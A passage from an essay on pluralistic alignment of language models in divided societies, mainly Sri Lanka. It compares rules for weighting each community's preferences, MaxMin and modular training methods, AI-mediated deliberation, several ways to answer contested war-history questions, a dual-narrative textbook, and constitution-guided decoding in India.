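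The fourth step is the hardest to apply because the two communities will often disagree about which omissions matter, but it prevents a developer from dismissing a community's whole story because one part of it is false. Many Serbs begin the story of Srebrenica in 1992 and 1993, when Bosniak fighters based in the town raided nearby Serb villages and killed civilians. A history of the war that leaves out those raids is incomplete. A Serb account deserves the same standing as a Bosniak one if it includes both the raids and the genocide, but not if it uses the raids to deny the genocide.

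## Giving each community weight in the training data

Two accounts of a war can deserve equal standing but make up very unequal shares of a model's training data, because one community has more newspapers, more writers and more people available to rate the model's answers. A developer can correct for this by deciding before training how much each community's views should count. This approach works for values and narrative choices, but not for questions of fact such as a death toll.

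### Five rules applied to one invented value

Suppose a survey has the same make-up as the one behind the Sri Lankan values dataset, with 162 respondents from the majority and 43 from everyone else. Suppose also that 70 per cent of the majority and 20 per cent of the others endorse some value.

If the developer pools everyone and requires a simple majority, the value passes, because about 113 people from the majority community and 9 of the others endorse it, or 59.5 per cent of the total. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) treats such pooling as unfair in itself, because it disadvantages smaller groups even when their members agree with one another.

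If each community counts equally, the value fails, because the average of 70 and 20 per cent is 45. Each of the 43 has as much influence as 3.8 members of the majority. The outcome also depends on how many communities the developer recognises. If majority support were 90 per cent, the average would be 55 and the value would pass. But if the developer split the others into three communities, each still at 20 per cent, the average would drop to 37.5 and the value would fail, although nobody had changed their mind. Whether Hill-Country Tamils and Muslims count as separate communities could therefore decide whether a value counts as "national". Some minorities may not be on the list because, as *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) points out, people who share an unusual outlook may have nothing else in common that a census would record.

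A rule that requires a majority in every community also rejects the value, because only 20 per cent of the others endorse it.

Under the worst-off rule, the developer chooses the option that is best for the less satisfied community. Including the value satisfies 70 per cent of the majority and 20 per cent of the others, while leaving it out satisfies 30 per cent of the majority and 80 per cent of the others. The developer would therefore leave it out, because the less satisfied community is then at 30 per cent instead of 20. A model can also vary its answers, and if it expressed the value half the time, satisfaction would average 50 per cent in both communities.

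With separate models, the majority's model would express the value and the other model would not.

Now suppose the case is reversed, and 146 of the 162 endorse a different value, as do 32 of 40 people in a second community but only one of three in a third.

| Rule | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority | Passes (59.5%) | Passes (87.3%) |
| Equal weight per community | Fails (45%) | Passes (67.8%) |
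| Majority in every community | Fails | Fails |
| Worst-off community | Left out | Included |
| Separate model per community | Majority's model only | Two of the three models |

Two people have blocked a value that 87 per cent of respondents endorse. This could easily happen with the Sri Lankan survey, which had only three Burgher respondents. The worst-off rule avoids the problem because it gives no group a veto. It includes the second value because doing so satisfies a third of the smallest community, whereas leaving it out would satisfy only a tenth of the largest.

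The rules also give different results on real disputes. In the January 2024 poll on remembering Sri Lanka's war dead, unconditional freedom to do so narrowly failed the pooled test, but giving the four communities equal weight raises its support to 58 per cent. It still lacks a majority among Sinhalese and Muslims, so it fails the every-community rule, as does the version that lets the government set conditions. Unconditional freedom ranks higher under the worst-off rule because at least 42 per cent of each community supported it, whereas only 11 per cent of Tamils chose the conditional version.

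Requiring all communities to agree on each answer would leave a national model with few answers on the subjects that divide people most. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) compared demographic subgroups in a Singapore survey and found that they were unanimous on 49 of 214 questions, including half of those about security but none of the 12 about religion.

### Training for the worst-off community

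Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the worst-off rule into a form of preference training. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference training with human judges.) It works as follows:

1. Sort the judges into groups and fit a separate scoring rule to each group's choices. If nobody knows who belongs where, a program assigns each judge to the group whose rule best predicts that judge's choices, refits the rules, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
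2. Score the model's current answers by each group's rule and find the group with the lowest average.
3. Adjust the model to raise that group's score, while keeping it close to its starting point.
4. Score the answers again, since a different group may now be lowest, and repeat.

In a small test, 80 per cent of the simulated preferences favoured positive film reviews and 20 per cent favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long, while the new method's were positive and short. In a larger test, GPT-4 made the judgements. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, a single scoring rule predicted the majority's choices 71.6 per cent of the time and the minority's 42 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

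For one pair of groups, the new method's answers beat the original model's 60 per cent of the time by the smaller group's standards. Answers from ordinary training on the ten-to-one data did so 45 per cent of the time. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because the method seems to have learned its scoring rules from equal numbers of users in each group. With equal numbers, ordinary training won 52 per cent of the time.

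A review can be both positive and short, so the first test had an answer that pleased everyone. There may be no such answer for communities with rival histories. If Sinhalese judges score an answer highly only when it begins with LTTE attacks, and Tamil judges only when it begins with 1956, raising the lowest score means alternating between the two openings or finding a third kind of answer that neither side likes much.

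Later work found the method least reliable for small minorities, the groups that need it most. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that the minority had to supply about 20 per cent of the data before its results came near the majority's. Neither of Sri Lanka's Tamil communities makes up that much of the population. The method fits each group's scoring rule to that group's choices alone, so a small group gets an inaccurate rule, and training then pushes the model toward preferences that the group may not have.

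The proposed remedy is to learn from everyone's choices which features of an answer people care about, such as clarity or politeness, and to use each group's own choices only to weight those features for that group. This improved win rates by up to 20 per cent. It should work well for tastes that groups share to different degrees. But a feature that matters only to a small group, such as whether an answer calls the war's last battlefield Mullivaikkal, might be left off the shared list.

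Mukherjee and colleagues also proved that, in their model, the lowest-scoring group, which counts as the worst off, is the one whose preferences are spread most evenly across the possible answers. A divided or indifferent community could therefore get the extra attention instead of a united community with a serious grievance. Comparing scores between groups is doubtful anyway, because a judge's choice between two answers shows which one the judge prefers but not how much it matters to them.

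Always favouring the worst-off group may not serve that group best. In tests on survey questions from eight countries, *APPA* (2026) found that this approach left the worst-off group less well represented than did a method that kept adjusting every group's weight.

In October 2026, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, dropped the requirement that everybody get the same answers. Their method trains a single model that takes account of the groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, so a user can count as both Sinhalese and Catholic. The researchers measured *distortion*, the satisfaction a group would get from the best single mix of answers for its members divided by the satisfaction it actually gets. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard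 method that ignores groups. This means the worst-served group got about 7 per cent less satisfaction than the best single mix would have given it, instead of 22 per cent less.

Small groups again need more data, because the method's accuracy for a group depends on how many of its members take part. If a developer recruited Sri Lankans at random, it would need about 27 times as many participants to serve Hill-Country Tamils as accurately as Sinhalese. Recruiting more people from small groups would reduce that number. A harder problem is that the method optimises for what each group likes, which is right for questions about coffee but would lead a model to tell each community the story it already prefers about 1948.

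### Joining a main model to community models

Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Pluralism*, kept the communities in separate models and combined their output afterwards. They fine-tuned one small model on each community's texts. When a user asks a question, every community model writes a comment, and a larger main model uses the comments in one of three ways:

- It summarises all of them in one answer.
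- It picks the comment that best fits a viewpoint the user has named, and answers on that basis.
- It works out how likely it would be to give each possible answer after reading each comment, then takes a weighted average.

The weighted average is d = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub>, where *d*<sub>i</sub> is the model's probabilities after it reads community *i*'s comment and *w*<sub>i</sub> is that community's weight. Somebody still has to choose the weights. The first value gets 59.5 per cent again if the weights match the shares of respondents in the invented survey, and 45 per cent if the weights are equal.

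The models in these tests are now several generations old. The summaries covered 28 per cent more of the relevant values than the best alternative with Llama 2 as the main model, and 50 per cent more with ChatGPT. The community models were trained on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning American news and social media, and the answers moved 25.8 per cent closer to opinion in the United States but only 9.3 per cent closer in Nigeria. Adding a model trained on African culture brought answers for Nigeria and Kenya 6.7 per cent closer to local opinion, and nothing else had to be retrained. This flexibility is the main attraction for a country like Sri Lanka, where a developer could add a model for the northern Muslims later if the first version had overlooked them.

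However, the main model still has considerable control over the final answer. On average, the final answer reflected only 51 per cent of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences came from no community model. If the main model had learned the majority's account, it could drop the northern Muslims' comment and fill the gap from its own training.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that the method assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test. A Tamil model trained on texts from the years when the LTTE silenced its Tamil critics would represent the LTTE's views more than those of Tamils in general. Running many models for each question is also slow and complicated, so *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to give several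 views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the general public finds acceptable. That definition is risky in a divided country because the majority may consider a minority's whole account unacceptable.

### Deliberation instead of counting

All of these methods treat people's opinions as fixed. Deliberation lets people respond to one another first, and may produce a position that nobody held at the start. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested this on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, using an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

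Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and showed the group the leading drafts. Members ranked these themselves, privately criticised the winning draft, and then ranked a new set of drafts written in response to the criticisms.

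In 75 groups, a participant with some training and a cash incentive acted as a human mediator and also wrote statements. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process, but it did not rise in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

The treatment of minorities is encouraging. Dissenters made up 29 per cent of a divided group on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. That weight rose to 0.36 after the round of criticism, and most people still preferred the revised statement. But people who changed their minds moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

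These results may not carry over to communities that have recently been at war, for several reasons. The researchers screened the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments, and similar screening would rule out much of what Sinhalese and Tamils most need to discuss. In a separate assembly of 200 people chosen to match the British population, opinion moved on prisons and asylum but not on Brexit, even though Brexit had caused almost no deaths. The machine also doesn't check facts. If the two halves of a group disagreed about how many people died in the last months of Sri Lanka's war, it might write a statement that mentions "thousands of deaths", which both sides could endorse but which is too vague to be informative.

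If organisers drew groups of five at random from Sri Lanka's population, about half the groups would contain no Sri Lankan Tamil, and seven in eight would contain no Hill-Country Tamil. The second model also has to predict what each person would endorse, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay about the Habermas Machine, warns that these predictions may be less accurate for people who write in languages or dialects that models handle poorly. The essay adds that a system in which participants never meet may fail to build trust or empathy. After a war, however, keeping people apart may allow them to write honestly.

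The closest thing to a wartime test took place between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes work with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza first held separate online dialogues, then a joint one. The organisers expected unequal numbers from each side and did not want to turn anyone away, so they ranked each statement by its support in the group that liked it least. GPT-4 models rewrote the best-supported ideas as clear statements, human experts reviewed them, and participants voted on them.

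The result was five statements to world leaders and five to people in the region, each with at least 84 per cent support on every side. When the organisers also divided participants by age, sex and religiosity, one small subgroup could block a statement that bridged the main divide, so they added a second ranking method that did not depend on fixed groups.

This shows that people on opposite sides of a war can agree on demands about the future. It is weak evidence that they could agree on a history for a language model, because the participants were already committed to working with the other side and were writing appeals, not an account of 1948.

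Some critics think agreement is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an objection by the scholar Volpe that a machine built to maximise consensus may work against deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not make consensus its purpose. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. A developer dealing with a contested history would find that kind of statement more useful than a compromise.

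### Lijphart, Horowitz and the likely side effects

Political scientists have argued for decades about how divided countries should share power, and their arguments help predict what these rules would do to a model. Arend Lijphart, in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), recommended that leaders of all the main communities govern together, that each community have a veto over its vital interests, that posts and money go to communities in proportion to their size, and that each community run its own affairs where possible. The every-community rule gives each community a veto, while separate models give them a form of autonomy.

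Donald Horowitz, in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), thought such guarantees gave leaders little reason to moderate their positions. A politician who needs only Tamil votes has most to fear from a rival who accuses him of betraying the Tamils. Horowitz preferred electoral rules under which candidates need votes from other communities. The peacebuilders' ranking method follows a similar logic, because a statement succeeds only if the other side supports it.

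Lijphart's approach risks making the divisions between groups more rigid. Bosnia's 1995 constitution reserves its three-member presidency for a Bosniak, a Croat and a Serb. Jews and Roma cannot stand for election to it, which the European Court of Human Rights ruled discriminatory in 2009. A training set with one quota for Sinhalese and another for Tamils would similarly leave out people with one Sinhalese and one Tamil parent, and a model trained on it might learn to treat every opinion as either Sinhalese or Tamil. Lijphart later argued that groups should form themselves through proportional elections instead of having a constitution name them. A developer could do something similar by letting respondents describe themselves in their own words, choose several communities or choose none.

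Horowitz's approach risks producing bland statements. A sentence saying that all communities suffered in the war would win support everywhere, but one saying that the Forest Department took land from returning Muslims might not, because it embarrasses the state that most Sinhalese support. The essay on the Habermas Machine concedes that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". Even the paper on the peacebuilders avoids the word "occupation" to stay neutral, though it acknowledges that the term has legal significance and is central to many participants' lives.

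Horowitz hoped for moderation, and Sri Lanka has tried one version of his idea. Since 1982 its voters have been able to mark second and third choices for president, so that a candidate who fell short of half might need support from other communities. First choices decided every election through 2019, when Gotabaya Rajapaksa won with overwhelmingly Sinhalese votes. Second choices were first counted in 2024. The system does little to encourage moderation when the largest community can win alone, and training a model to please a simple majority of judges would have the same weakness. To encourage moderation, the developer would have to require that each community's account also win support from outside that community.

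Nobody has tested these predictions on a language model, and the analogy is limited because politicians respond to incentives and a newspaper archive does not. The incentives would affect only people who write or judge answers knowing how the developer will use them. For those people, a mixed approach seems best. Each community could supply its own account without anyone else's permission, and judges from the other communities could then say whether the wording is fair. These judges should not be able to veto well-documented facts.

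### Text, judges, safety and sample sizes

None of these rules can give weight to text that a developer does not have. If Tamil sources made up 5 per cent of a collection and the developer wanted them to count for half, each Tamil source would have to appear 19 times as often as each other source. Models tend to memorise passages that they see many times, so a chatbot might repeat a survivor's testimony word for word. Adding new material is safer and more useful than repeating the old. It could include local Tamil newspapers and interviews with people who have agreed to this use, especially people from groups that publish little, such as Hill-Country Tamils. Even careful projects often cover only a country's largest language. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) draws on nationally representative surveys in five countries, including India, but Hindi is the only Indian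 language among the five languages it covers.

Judges should come from every community and give their own opinions rather than guess what a typical citizen would think. The developer should record which community each judgement came from, because no later method can reliably reweight judgements without that label.

That record can put people at risk. Sri Lankan police have arrested people under anti-terrorism law for commemorating the LTTE's dead, so an honest answer about mourning could be dangerous if it leaked. Muthugala and colleagues collected no names, let respondents decline sensitive questions and allowed them to stop at any point. These sensible precautions do not fully protect very small groups. When results are published by ethnicity and only three respondents are Burghers, anyone who knows two of them may be able to work out the third's answers. For this reason, Konya and colleagues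 limited the personal details they collected. A developer can also withhold separate results for any group below a set size, such as ten people, while still publishing how many took part.

A survey needs about 385 people from each community, or roughly 1,540 for Sri Lanka's four largest, to get a margin of error of five percentage points at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A random national sample of 1,540 would include only about 42 Hill-Country Tamils, with a margin of 15 points, so the developer has to recruit more of them deliberately. The developer should also report each community's sample size with the results. Otherwise, a reader who learns that every community endorsed a value cannot tell whether one of them was represented by only three people.

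## Ways for a model to answer a contested question

A model that has learned every community's account of a war still has to give one answer when someone asks about it. It could merge the accounts into one, report several and say who holds each, give users their own community's account, or decline to answer. It could also state the established facts first and then report the accounts.

### Three kinds of pluralism

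Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguished three ways for a model to reflect disagreement:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model gives every reasonable answer to a question, separately or combined in one response.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified, such as a religion or a school of philosophy.
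- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

Reporting several attributed accounts is Overton pluralism. A merged answer also counts if it keeps every account, but merging two opposed accounts usually leaves only what they share. Giving users their own community's account is steerable pluralism, with the model choosing the perspective for them. Stating the facts first limits Overton pluralism to what the evidence leaves open, and declining to answer is not a form of pluralism.

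None of the five is distributional, because distributional pluralism concerns how often a model gives each answer. A distributional model of Sri Lanka would give most people the Sinhala nationalist account and some people the Tamil nationalist one, regardless of who was asking. This would be useful for predicting survey results, but chance would determine which account a pupil got in a history lesson.

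The definition of a "reasonable" answer causes problems in a divided country. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. By the second criterion, the claim that Sri Lanka's army killed no civilians could count as reasonable, although the evidence contradicts it. The researchers warn that a badly drawn Overton window can produce false balance, and suggest stating how much support each answer has. This helps only if the model distinguishes how strong the evidence is from how many people agree.

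Ordinary training does not seem to produce distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues measured the distance between several models' answers and survey answers, before and after the models went through fine-tuning and preference training. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. For Google's Gemma, the distance from Japanese opinion rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and most of the other models also moved further from the public's answers. The trained models concentrated on fewer answers, as in preference collapse, so a developer who wants a model to give several accounts probably has to train it to do so.

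### Five answers about the end of Sri Lanka's war

Suppose someone asks what happened in the last months of Sri Lanka's war. The "Sinhalese reader" and "Tamil reader" below hold the common account of their community, which many Sinhalese and Tamils do not. A merged answer might read:

> In early 2009 the Sri Lankan army defeated the LTTE in the north-east of the island and ended a war that had lasted more than 25 years. Civilians suffered terribly in the fighting, and both sides have faced accusations of abuse. Sri Lankans are still trying to come to terms with what happened.

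The Sinhalese reader can accept every word but does not learn why Tamils mourn on the day the army declared victory. The Tamil reader will notice that the answer omits who the civilians were and who killed them. An outsider gets a quick summary but cannot tell whether hundreds of people died or tens of thousands.

Here is an answer with two attributed accounts:

> Many Sinhalese describe the end of the war as a rescue in which the army freed civilians whom the LTTE was using as human shields, and ended decades of terrorism. Many Tamils describe it as a massacre in which the army shelled civilians trapped near the village of Mullivaikkal and killed tens of thousands of them.

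Both readers find their own side's account in terms they recognise, and both also read the other side's. But each can dismiss the other account as propaganda, because the answer gives no evidence for either. The outsider is worse off, since the shelling and the human shields both look like matters of opinion, and the answer doesn't make clear that both could have happened.

To give users the account of their own community, the model has to guess the community from a name, a language or an earlier conversation. It might tell a user it takes to be Sinhalese:

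> In May 2009 the army defeated the LTTE, which was holding Tamil civilians as human shields. Soldiers led the survivors out, and for the first time in decades one government controlled the whole island.

And a user it takes to be Tamil:

> In early 2009 the army shelled Tamil civilians trapped on a narrow strip of coast. Tens of thousands may have died. Families mourn them every 18 May, sometimes in defiance of a ban.

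Answers that give readers their own community's account are the most comfortable to read. A Sinhalese reader never learns about the shelling, and a Tamil reader never learns that the LTTE shot Tamils who tried to escape. For a reader from neither community, the model has to choose an account on some other basis, probably the language of the question. A Tamil whose brother the LTTE forcibly recruited may not want the "Tamil" answer at all. Sorensen and colleagues warn that such broad labels hide differences among the people they describe. This approach is much less risky when the user chooses the perspective, for example by asking how Tamil nationalists describe the end of the war, because the user then knows whose account it is.

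Declining takes the fewest words:

> This is a sensitive subject on which Sri Lankans disagree. A history book or a teacher may be able to help.

A pupil who takes this advice will end up with the majority's account if their schoolbook covers only the army's victory. The Sinhalese reader then misses a chance to learn something, and the Tamil reader gets no acknowledgement of the dead. The outsider will probably ask a different chatbot. Declining makes more sense for narrower requests, such as identifying people in a photograph of a banned commemoration.

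An answer that gives the established facts first could read:

> By early 2009 the army had driven the LTTE and a large number of Tamil civilians onto a small strip of coast. A UN panel found credible allegations that army shelling killed most of the civilians who died there, and that the LTTE stopped people from leaving and shot some who tried. The army declared victory on 18 May. Nobody knows how many civilians died. The panel could not rule out as many as 40,000, while a government count found about 9,000 deaths but did not separate civilians from fighters. The government denies that its forces committed war crimes, and no international court has ruled on the matter. Many Sinhalese remember these months as the defeat of terrorism and the rescue of civilians, while many Tamils remember them as a massacre of their people, which many Tamil organisations call genocide.

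The outsider gains most from this answer, which makes clear what is known, what is uncertain and who believes what. The Sinhalese reader sees the LTTE's crimes and the rescue acknowledged, but only after reading about the shelling. The Tamil reader sees the dead acknowledged, but "credible allegations" may seem cold to someone who lost a parent there, and the word "genocide" appears last and only as other people's view.

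This form also has drawbacks. It is about two and a half times as long as the merged answer, and somebody has to decide which facts are established. Because it starts in early 2009, it leaves out the LTTE's earlier attacks and the language policy of 1956. It also doesn't mention the northern Muslims.

### Whether readers accept the other side's account

No published study appears to have compared these five forms in a country with rival national histories, but two American studies tested related ones. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 1,208 people judge eight models' answers to 60 questions. The researchers counted a viewpoint as covered only if the people who held it felt the answer represented them well. On average, answers covered 35% to 41% of the reasonable viewpoints on a question, depending on the model.

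The same research is also evidence against merged answers. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models that seemed more politically neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints, though the correlation was moderate.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether people would tolerate an answer that included their opponents' case. They had 7,434 Americans each rate answers on four of 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. The "balanced" answer had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. They measured approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

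| Answer from GPT-5.4 | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On average, people approved of the balanced answer almost as much as one that argued only their own side, so a company has less commercial reason than it might think to tell each community what it wants to hear. But approval fell more sharply in some cases, including by 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

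Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Much of the disagreement about the end of Sri Lanka's civil war in 2009 is factual, and it divides people who were recently at war, unlike American disagreements about vouchers. Sri Lankans might well be less tolerant of a balanced answer.

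### A schoolbook with two histories

The best-known attempt to teach rival national histories side by side came from a Palestinian educationalist, Sami Adwan, and two Israelis, the psychologist Dan Bar-On and the historian Eyal Naveh. According to *The PRIME Shared History Project* (Bar-On and Adwan, 2006), it began in 2002, during the second intifada (a Palestinian uprising), when six Palestinian and six Jewish Israeli teachers met for a series of workshops in East Jerusalem. The organisers often did not know until the last minute whether the Palestinians would get permits to attend.

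The organisers thought that Israelis and Palestinians were not ready for a joint narrative and perhaps never would be, so they had each group write its own account of the Balfour Declaration of 1917 (in which Britain promised to support a Jewish national home in Palestine), the war of 1948, and the first intifada of 1987. The two accounts appear side by side on each page, with an empty column between them for pupils' own thoughts.

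When the teachers read both accounts in their own languages, they mostly asked for information, such as who a person was or why an event got so little space. Hardly anyone attacked the other side's right to its story. Bar-On and Adwan thought this was because all the teachers felt secure about their own account. If they are right, a Tamil reader might find the Sinhalese account easier to read if the answer also states the Tamil one properly.

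Pupils' reactions varied more. Some Israeli pupils were suspicious and asked, "Are these texts really translated into Arabic and taught there?" Some Palestinian pupils wanted to meet Israeli pupils to discuss the texts, while others immediately began looking for faults in the other side's account. One Israeli teacher's class consisted mostly of Arab pupils and the children of immigrants and foreign workers. Many of them had never learned the Israeli account, so she had to teach them that first.

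The organisers chose not to approach the education ministries, expecting them to obstruct the project. In 2010 Israel's ministry ordered Sha'ar Hanegev High School, near Gaza, to stop using the book and summoned the principal. The school had been using it with 15 pupils in an optional class, according to The Forward's *Banned Textbook Offers a Lesson in Mideast Politics*. *Past Fails to Pass Barriers* (Global Issues, 2010) reports that Zvi Zameret, the official responsible, called both narratives "incomplete, ill-informed and misleading". The ministry said the order was not a ban because it had never approved the book, according to Croitoru's *Difficult Times for a Visionary Project* (2010).

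In the same month, the Palestinian ministry stopped two schools near Jericho from using the book. Global Issues reports that the ministry first gave permission and then withdrew it, whereas The Forward reports that it banned the book when it learned the schools were using it. Nearly all 2,000 copies ended up in a warehouse. Youth groups, university students and gap-year classes later read the book, according to The JC's *The prof who pioneered a non-partisan approach to Mid-East history*, but Israeli schools still could not use it.

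*Truth over narrative*, a Jerusalem Post editorial, supported the Israeli decision on the grounds that the book assumed there was no objective historical truth. This is a poor reason to keep a book from 15 volunteers, but parallel columns do have a real weakness here. Bar-On and Adwan cite earlier research on ordinary schoolbooks, which found that Israeli texts counted 600,000 to 700,000 Palestinian refugees in 1948 and Palestinian texts more than a million. A pupil who saw those figures in facing columns would have no way to choose between them.

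Another worry was that pupils would lose faith in their own people's story. Shoshana Steinberg, a psychologist on the project, told The Forward that children in the pilot classes became "even more confident that their narrative was right". That might reassure a minister who shared that worry, but it also suggests that people can read both accounts without moving closer together.

Controlled experiments give a better idea of what such teaching does. In *Look, Each Side Says Something Different*, Goldberg and Ron (2014) randomly assigned 75 Jewish and 85 Arab pupils in Israel to four groups. One group learned the official account of how the Palestinian refugee problem began, one learned both communities' narratives with an emphasis on empathy, one compared conflicting sources critically, and a control group had no such lesson. The pupils then discussed the subject in Jewish-Arab pairs. Jewish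 pupils dominated the discussion less after the dual-narrative and critical lessons. Pupils who had learned only the official account agreed on a solution less often than the other groups.

*Looking at their side of the conflict?* (2014) reports results from 176 pupils, possibly including many of the same ones. The single official narrative reduced their interest in the other side's perspective, while the dual narrative increased it, especially among Arab pupils. Jewish pupils saw their own side as less responsible after the dual-narrative lessons and more responsible after the critical ones, while Arab pupils showed the opposite pattern. Presenting two accounts side by side may therefore affect readers quite differently from having them check accounts against evidence.

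Goldberg, one of the researchers, had a personal stake in the question. In *Cutting Across Time*, he recounts that an education minister had pressed his publishers to shred a textbook he co-wrote because it included a Palestinian historian's view. Random assignment makes the findings more convincing than his opinion alone would be, but another team should repeat the experiment.

For chatbots, the schoolbook mainly suggests that people can read an opposing account calmly when their own is beside it. But the pupils had a teacher who made sure they read both columns and could respond when somebody got upset. A chatbot user can stop after the first paragraph or ask for the other account to be removed. The teachers also wrote their own side's account, whereas a model composes both from the text it learned from and may write one more skilfully than the other. The book had only two columns, and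 the same format in Sri Lanka would leave no room for the northern Muslims. Everyone who opens the book sees the same words, so critics can argue about them in public, while a chatbot's answer can change with the language or wording of the question.

### Steering answers by India's constitution

A developer could also use a standard that all communities already share, such as the national constitution. Mukhopadhyay, Kasat and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-level Bias Elimination through a Decoding Approach with Knowledge Augmentation*, tried this for India with a system named AMBEDKAR, after the constitution's main drafter. The system relies on Articles 14 to 17, which guarantee equality before the law, prohibit discrimination on grounds such as religion and caste, provide for equal opportunity in public employment, and abolish untouchability.

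The system leaves the model that writes the answer unchanged and intervenes as it chooses each token:

1. The writing model proposes its most probable next tokens.
2. A second model, the verifier, scores each candidate. The researchers had trained it on 10,000 questions and answers about the four articles.
3. The verifier scores each candidate twice, once with the original prompt and once with a version in which a telling word has changed, such as "violent" to "peaceful".
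4. The system picks the candidate whose probability changes least between the two prompts.

The measure of change for a candidate *y* is

D(*y*) = ½ *p* ln(*p*/*m*) + ½ *q* ln(*q*/*m*),

where *p* and *q* are its probabilities under the two prompts and *m* is their average. Suppose a sentence describes a violent protest by people whose identity is hidden. If "Muslim" has a probability of 0.30 after "violent" and 0.05 after "peaceful", D is about 0.05. If "local" has probabilities of 0.20 and 0.18, D is about 0.0003, so the system writes "local".

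To test the method, the researchers took sentences from Indian news reports, hid the religion or caste of the people in them, and had models fill the gap. They counted each correct guess as a sign of bias. When the writing model and the verifier came from different model families, correct guesses about religion fell by an average of 26.41 percentage points, a relative drop of 77 per cent. Correct guesses about caste fell by 15 points. Generating each token took about 6 per cent longer.

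Comparing the two prompts contributed more to this than the constitution did. In a test of the separate parts, models guessed the religion correctly 75 per cent of the time with no intervention, 58 per cent with only the constitutional training, 37 per cent with only the prompt comparison, and 24 per cent with both.

Correct guesses are also an odd measure of bias. If the hidden word was "Dalit" and the model wrote "Muslim", the test recorded no bias, although "Muslim" might be the more prejudiced answer. A correct guess might only show that the model knows who protested about job quotas in Uttar Pradesh.

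In one of the researchers' own examples, the model completed a sentence about discrimination in an election. Without the verifier, it had a Dalit candidate describe facing discrimination. With the verifier, the candidate became a teacher who recognises that "personal identity can influence public engagement in various ways". This version avoids stereotypes but leaves out the discrimination. A history of untouchability written this way would omit the practice that Article 17 abolished. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their measure misses harms that come from framing.

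### Whether a constitution can stand above the communities

The case for using a constitution is fairly strong where it protects people from each other. The text is public, citizens can try to amend it, and it has a better claim to authority than an AI company's policy. Hindu nationalists and pluralists in India both say they support equality before the law, so neither could easily object to a model that refuses to demean Dalits or Muslims.

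Indians dispute other parts of the same document, including Article 44, which urges the state to adopt one civil code for all religions, and the word "secular", which an amendment added to the preamble in 1976. They also disagree about what equality requires. Government rules deny Muslim and Christian Dalits the reserved jobs open to Hindu Dalits, and a model could not determine from Article 14 alone whether that is fair. Ambedkar himself told parliament in 1953 that he would be the first to burn the constitution.

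The difficulty is greater in Sri Lanka, where the constitution favors one side. It gives Buddhism the foremost place, and since 1983 it has forbidden anyone to advocate a separate state. A model that enforced the whole text might refuse even to explain what Tamil separatists wanted. Israel has Basic Laws instead of a single written constitution, and one of them reserves national self-determination in the country to the Jewish people. Most Palestinians in the West Bank could not vote for the parliament that passed it.

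A developer can still use the principles that every community accepts, and polls can identify them. In Sri Lanka, about nine in ten people in each community agreed that minorities' rights deserve protection. A developer can use such principles to decide how a model treats and describes people, but not to settle how many civilians died in 2009 or where the story of the war should begin.

### A test judged by the communities themselves

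Nobody seems to have tested whether communities in a divided country find a model's answers both accurate and fair. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works published up to October 2026. None of the four that tested Overton pluralism against human opinion and met the review's criteria compared countries or subgroups.

Wu and Bodhwani also show why that matters. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large, choose option A. A model that swapped the two figures would be badly wrong about both groups but would still correctly predict 50 per cent overall.

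A test for Sri Lanka could work like this:

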